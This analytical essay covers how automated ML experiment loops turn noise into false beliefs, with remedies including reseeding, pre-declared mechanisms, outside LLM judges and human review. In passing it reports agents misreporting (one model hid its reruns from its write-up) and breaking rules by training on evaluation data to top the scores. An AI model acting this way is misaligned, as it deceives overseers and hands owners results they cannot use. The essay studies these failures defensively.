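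In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) points to a similar but larger-scale gap in the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in the time a person would need. For matching models, estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than what OpenAI found in its own research and 41 times longer than Google's figure. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived the benchmark estimates from a different index of ability, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the tasks or the scoring differed.

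How agents are scored may also affect how honestly they explain their results. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol could raise its score by rerunning, and it left the reruns out of its write-up. When the same model worked on the TabPFN question, it had no single score to raise, and a reviewer would read its paper. There it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In TasteVal, the final grade comes from test data that the Researcher never sees, so picking a lucky run gains it little. TasteVal's auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, although careful instructions may also have contributed.

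## How wrong attributions build up in automated experiment loops, and what catches them

An ordinary experiment loop has only one score and, unlike TasteVal, no hidden final test. The loop uses that score to decide which changes to keep, and the agent uses it again to explain why they worked.

### How a lucky run becomes a belief

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a simple example of an automated experiment loop. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes it as an agent tuning a model by editing its training code under a fixed compute budget. Suppose such a loop starts from the invented recipe used earlier, whose loss averages 3.280 with seed noise of 0.004. The agent raises the weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, from 0.10 to 0.12. The change has no real effect, but the run gets a lucky seed and ends with a loss of 3.273.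 The loop keeps the edit, and the agent writes in its log that stronger weight decay helps.

The agent then tries 0.11 and 0.14. Both are exactly as good as the original value, so they end near 3.280 and look like failures. The agent now has three results that seem to show that 0.12 is best. The later experiments appear to confirm the mistake because the loop compares each of them with one lucky score.

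Over many experiments, such mistakes are almost certain. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement, the loop keeps five of them on average, and the chance that it keeps none is only 0.6%. If another ten changes help and the loop detects half of them, it keeps about five useful changes and five useless ones, and the agent explains all ten in the log with equal confidence.

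A loop that keeps any run with the best score so far does about as badly. When no change has any effect, the k-th run, counting the baseline as the first, is the best so far with probability 1/k. After 100 changes,

expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The best of those 101 runs will have a loss about 0.010 below the recipe's true average, so the log shows a gain of 0.010 from four changes that did nothing. That best result also blocks real progress, because a later change that truly lowers the loss by 0.005 has only about an 11% chance of beating it.

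In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) audited a loop that tried to improve SmolVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot. The loop started from a version with a reported success rate of 55%. In round 2, a policy made by combining model weights succeeded in 63 of 100 test episodes, and the loop recorded it as the champion. Later rounds tried rebalancing the data, training longer and several other changes, but all scored between 47% and 55%. After repeated tests totaling 1,200 episodes, the champion's success rate was 56.5%. Yu calculates that the best of 27 noisy tests like these overstates a policy's success rate by 9.8 points on average.

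The best of the later attempts looked eight points worse than the champion but were only 1.5 points below its true rate. A test of 100 episodes has a standard error of about five points, so the loop had no good evidence that those attempts were worse. It still ruled out these kinds of change and did not retry them. Yu counts this as a benefit because it redirected effort, but one or two of the rejected ideas may have deserved another test.

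### When a wrong reason does harm

A loop can still produce a better model despite these problems. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and scored the improved versions on a million flights the agents never saw. In their main study, they ran six pairings of agent software and language model 52 times each. The starting program had an AUC of 0.7148 (0.5 is chance), and every run that followed the rules beat it. Taking the best rule-following run out of three raised the median AUC by a further 0.008.

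The agents' explanations played no part in this selection. The selection worked because its test had 100,000 flights, so the noise was small compared with the real differences between attempts. A team that only wants a better program for the same kind of flights can ignore the explanations.

The same runs were a poor guide to why one result was better than another. Scores from identical runs within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Someone who compared three runs each of two agents on the same model would have preferred the weaker agent 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of this variation came from what the agent and the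 hosted model did during the run. Retraining the winning program with new seeds could therefore confirm that the program is good, but not that a new prompt or agent had made it good.

Knowing why a change helped matters more when someone uses the result elsewhere. On flights from the following year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain, which suggests that much of what the agents had found was specific to the year they tuned on. Moving a recipe to a larger model carries a similar risk, and each useless change in the recipe is one more thing to maintain or retest. When a later run fails, the person debugging it has to consider those changes as possible causes, and may hesitate to remove one that was logged as helpful.

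Safety claims depend heavily on why a model behaves as it does. If a developer credits a new data filter with making a model refuse dangerous requests, when the cause was a lucky seed, the next model trained with that filter may not refuse them. The developer may also have dropped other precautions by then.

A high score can also need an explanation because the run broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke them, either by training on the labelled evaluation file or by computing features from the batch of flights they were scoring. These ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770, so a loop that chose only by score would have picked a program that its owner could not use.

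### Settings that did nothing

The largest set of experiments shows a different source of false beliefs. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed over 27 days. The task was to detect collisions in dashcam videos, and the score was average precision, a measure of ranking quality between 0 and 1. Li modelled the best score after N experiments as

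best score = a − b × N^(−c)

where a is the eventual limit, b sets the size of the initial gap, and a larger c means faster progress. Over the whole project, c was 0.34. Among the 3,003 experiments after the last of four bug fixes, it was 0.11. Halving the remaining gap takes about 8 times as many experiments when c is 0.34 and about 550 times as many when it is 0.11. Li concludes that bug fixes, not the agents' search, drove most of the apparent progress.

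The comparison probably exaggerates this somewhat. By the time of the last fix, the agents had already found the video features that gave the best results, so slower progress was to be expected. The formula also fits the whole project poorly. Rerunning the same configurations before and after each fix would give a better estimate of how much the bugs affected the results. Still, the best recorded score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 during the three days of fixes, and one fix changed the test data, so part of that rise may not reflect better models.

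Two of the bugs could mislead agents about what caused a result. The program ignored the agents' choice of loss function, and it always averaged the video frames, even when the configuration specified a more selective method. Runs that differed only in these settings were therefore repeats of the same recipe. Any difference between their results was noise, but an agent could reasonably conclude that one setting worked better. Li estimates that silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 experiments before people found and fixed them.

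The agents were good at repairing faults that stopped a run, and 52 of 64 automatic repairs worked at the first attempt. But a setting with no effect causes no error message, so nothing prompted a repair. A simple test could have caught both bugs within minutes by changing one setting and checking that the computation changed. Plumbline's comparisons with a trusted reference serve the same purpose for faults inside the training framework.

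Li's own conclusion about what mattered also depends on how the experiments are sampled. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores after the fixes, but only 50% when Li took equal numbers of experiments from each architecture. The agents had chosen which architectures to test most, so the 94% figure partly reflects their choices.

### Rerunning the winner

The most direct protection against lucky seeds is to measure the noise and rerun the best candidates. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this into a loop in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned small networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The agent searches using single runs. Afterwards, the system runs a fixed baseline with ten seeds to get its average error μ₀ and standard deviation σ, then runs the leading candidates with ten new seeds each. A candidate with average error μ passes if

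(μ₀ − μ) / σ ≥ 2

and if it also meets any safety requirement on every seed.

On the spacecraft rendezvous task, the average final distance from the target fell from 4.04 metres to 0.101 metres, a gain of 15 standard deviations. A difference that large hardly needed a test, and reseeding was more useful for choosing between the leading candidates. On a docking task, the best single run had an error score of 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. The system chose another configuration that averaged 0.38 and was much more consistent.

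Running ten seeds each for the baseline and two finalists takes 30 runs, compared with 57 for the search on the first task. That is practical for a small network, but for a language model that takes weeks to train, a team can usually reseed only at small scale. The threshold is also very strict for modest gains. With ten runs on each side, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.45σ, so a real improvement of one σ would pass only about 1% of the time.

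Jain and Linares also tested which of the agent's edits mattered by reverting them one at a time. On the first task, reverting any one of four edits seemed to make no difference, but reverting all four raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. They conclude that these edits matter only in combination. But each edit may well have a small effect of its own, which is a simpler explanation and fits the results at least as well. They ignored any effect smaller than half the baseline's noise, and that cutoff was 0.13 metres, more than the effect of all four edits together. A noise estimate from one recipe can be badly wrong for another. The winning configuration's noise was only 0.007 metres, and using that figure would have made the test far more sensitive.

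Retesting a finished model takes fewer resources than retraining it, but repeated testing can also cause errors. Yu simulated two equally good robot policies, using the success rate and noise from the real project. The simulation compared them with a standard significance test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and promoted the new policy as soon as it tested significantly better. A single test should be wrong 5% of the time, but repeated testing raised the error rate to 16.1% because each test was another chance for noise to produce a significant result.

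| Rule for promoting a new policy | False promotions | Chance of detecting a real 8-point gain | Average episodes to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, at least 12 points better | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| Standard test, repeated until significant | 16.1% | – | – |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Sequential likelihood test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The last two rules allow any number of looks. The betting test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new result that the new policy is better, at odds that would be fair if the two were equal. Writing W for the current stake, a result called Ville's inequality guarantees that

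P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

when the policies really are equal. With α = 0.05, the loop can check after every episode and promote the new policy if the stake reaches 20, and it will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee depends on both policies facing the same starting situations, so that shared luck cancels out. When Yu let luck affect each policy separately, even the tests that allow repeated looks at the data made false promotions in 12% to 50% of cases. Comparing two training recipes by one run each probably has the same problem, because a model with a lucky training seed keeps its advantage in every test episode. More testing then increases statistical confidence in a difference that another training run would not reproduce. Only training with new seeds can correct this.

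Strict rules can also leave a team with a worse model. Yu applied several rules to eight checkpoints from one training run. The rule requiring a 12-point lead produced only 0.001 false promotions per run, but the checkpoints it chose succeeded on held-out tasks 50.0% of the time. Taking the last checkpoint without testing gave 60.0%. This run improved steadily, which favours the last checkpoint, and testing would probably do better on a run that deteriorated late. But when most changes help, a loop that requires strong evidence for each one will discard many real improvements.

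### Declaring the mechanism in advance

Reseeding can show that a change helped but not why. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that improves recommendations in the Chinese video app Kuaishou and also checks why a change helped. Before each training experiment, an agent states the change, the causal steps by which it should help, and what should appear in the log if each step occurs. For example, a gate's activation should exceed 0.5 after training step 1,000, and a value near zero would mean that the gate has collapsed. The system confirms that the code makes the stated change and records these quantities. After the run, a language model judges each causal step as verified, broken or unclear. An ordinary program then marks the attribution as clear only if every causal step is verified, and the system does not build on a gain whose attribution is unclear.

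In one experiment, the agent reproduced a published design that multiplies a signal x by a gate, tanh(Vx), where V is learned and tanh keeps the gate between −1 and 1. AUC rose by 0.0003, and a simple loop would have kept the change. But the gate's activation had stayed near zero throughout training, so the system did not accept the gain. According to *AgentX*, the starting values of V were so small that the gate shut off the signal. The agent changed the formula to x × (1 + tanh(Vx)), which lets the signal through even when Vx is near zero. AUC then rose by 0.0022, and every step passed.

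The withheld gain is a convincing example because a gate that never opened could not have helped in the way the agent predicted. The diagnosis that followed is less complete. *AgentX* reports that the closed gate blocked gradients entirely, but the gradient of x × tanh(Vx) with respect to V is close to x² when Vx is near zero. V could therefore still have learned, so its starting values alone probably don't explain why the gate stayed shut. The repair seems to have worked even though part of the stated reason was wrong.

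Even if the gate had opened, that would not have proved it caused the gain, since a useless gate can open during a run with a lucky seed. Declaring a mechanism and reseeding catch different mistakes, so a loop benefits from doing both. Declaring a mechanism takes little computing, but somebody has to name a measurable sign of it in advance, and requiring that sign will delay good changes that work for an unexpected reason. A strict version of this rule would have held back batch normalisation, which helps even though its inventors' explanation was probably wrong.

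### Looking beneath the overall score

A change can also raise the overall score while damaging something that matters. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), an agent had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicts too much fire in several regions where little burns, so an agent can raise the global score by suppressing predicted fires, even if this also suppresses them in northern forests that do burn.

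| Candidate | Global score | Change in the northern (boreal) forest score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger suppression | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler suppression | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

A program outside the agent monitored the run and sent a summary of the evidence to a second language model, which acted as judge. The judge rejected the top-scoring candidate because of the damage to the forests, and the gentler one was accepted instead. The two candidates' global scores differed by only 0.0007, which was within the noise, so rejecting the top scorer did not measurably lower the global score. Both were within 0.006 of the original model's global score, so the accepted candidate may not have been an overall improvement.

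Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that an outside judge is necessary because an agent optimising a score is badly placed to notice that the score is misleading. Their evidence is one clear case. It gives their argument some support, because the agent's instructions already required regional checks and an agent without the monitor still damaged the same forests. But the judge and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so they may share blind spots. The monitor could also reopen a run after the agent had stopped, and in one case it forced another round of search, which ended by keeping the original model.

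This check takes little extra work when the results already exist for each region or type of task. But a team that examines many groups will find some whose results fell by chance, so it should choose the important groups in advance and measure the noise in each, which is larger than the noise in the overall average.

The individual tasks whose results changed can also show whether an edit was responsible. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves an agent's prompts, tools and control code instead of a model's training. After each edit, the system reruns a small batch of tasks and sorts them into fixed, newly failing, still failing and still passing. A language model then compares the records from before and after the edit, and has to consider whether the edit had any effect.

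Tasks often change outcome by chance. In the software-repair example described earlier, 15 tasks went from failure to success after GLM-5.2 changed the instructions, and another 15 went from success to failure. An agent that looked only at the 15 new successes could write a plausible explanation for each, much as models named causes in cases where nothing had changed.

Reading the code difference can sometimes rule out a proposed cause without another run. If an edit adds a reminder that appears only when the agent sends an email, it cannot have fixed a task in which the agent never tried to send one. Likewise, a fix for very long documents cannot explain a lower loss in a run that contained only short ones. This check cannot confirm a cause, and it does not help with a change that affects every update, such as a new optimiser.

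AutoSaddler's edits raised success rates by 9 to 10 percentage points on three benchmarks. The system chose its final version by its score on a separate set of tasks and then tested that version on other tasks, which guards against edits that fit only a few examples. Because the system chose by score, these gains don't show how often the written lessons were correct.

### Human review

People are usually the last check on a loop, and in Li's project they found the bugs that the agents had missed. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before examining the evidence may be less able to catch errors, because the explanation can influence how they interpret the evidence. A randomised trial could measure the strength of this influence by having experts make a series of analytical decisions with an agent that favours a randomly chosen option each time. The experts might, for example, choose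 the favoured option in 80% of the decisions.

This invented figure would be informative because the agent's lean is random. Experts and a good agent would normally agree often because both tend to be right. A random lean carries no information about which option is better, so any agreement beyond chance has to come from the lean's influence on the experts. If each decision had two options, experts who ignored the agent would match it about half the time. Experts who deferred on 60% of decisions and judged the other 40% independently would match it 80% of the time, since 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80.

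Agreement from a reviewer who deferred this much would be weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct explanations and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, approval raises the probability that an explanation is correct from 50% to only 53%. If the reviewer approved just 30% of the wrong ones, the probability would rise to 75%.

Reviewers might reduce this risk by examining the code diff, the individual runs and the variation between random seeds, then writing down their own explanation before reading the agent's. This would take too long for thousands of experiments, so a team would have to save it for changes it plans to scale up or cite in a safety claim. The team could test the reviews by including a few explanations it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewers approve.
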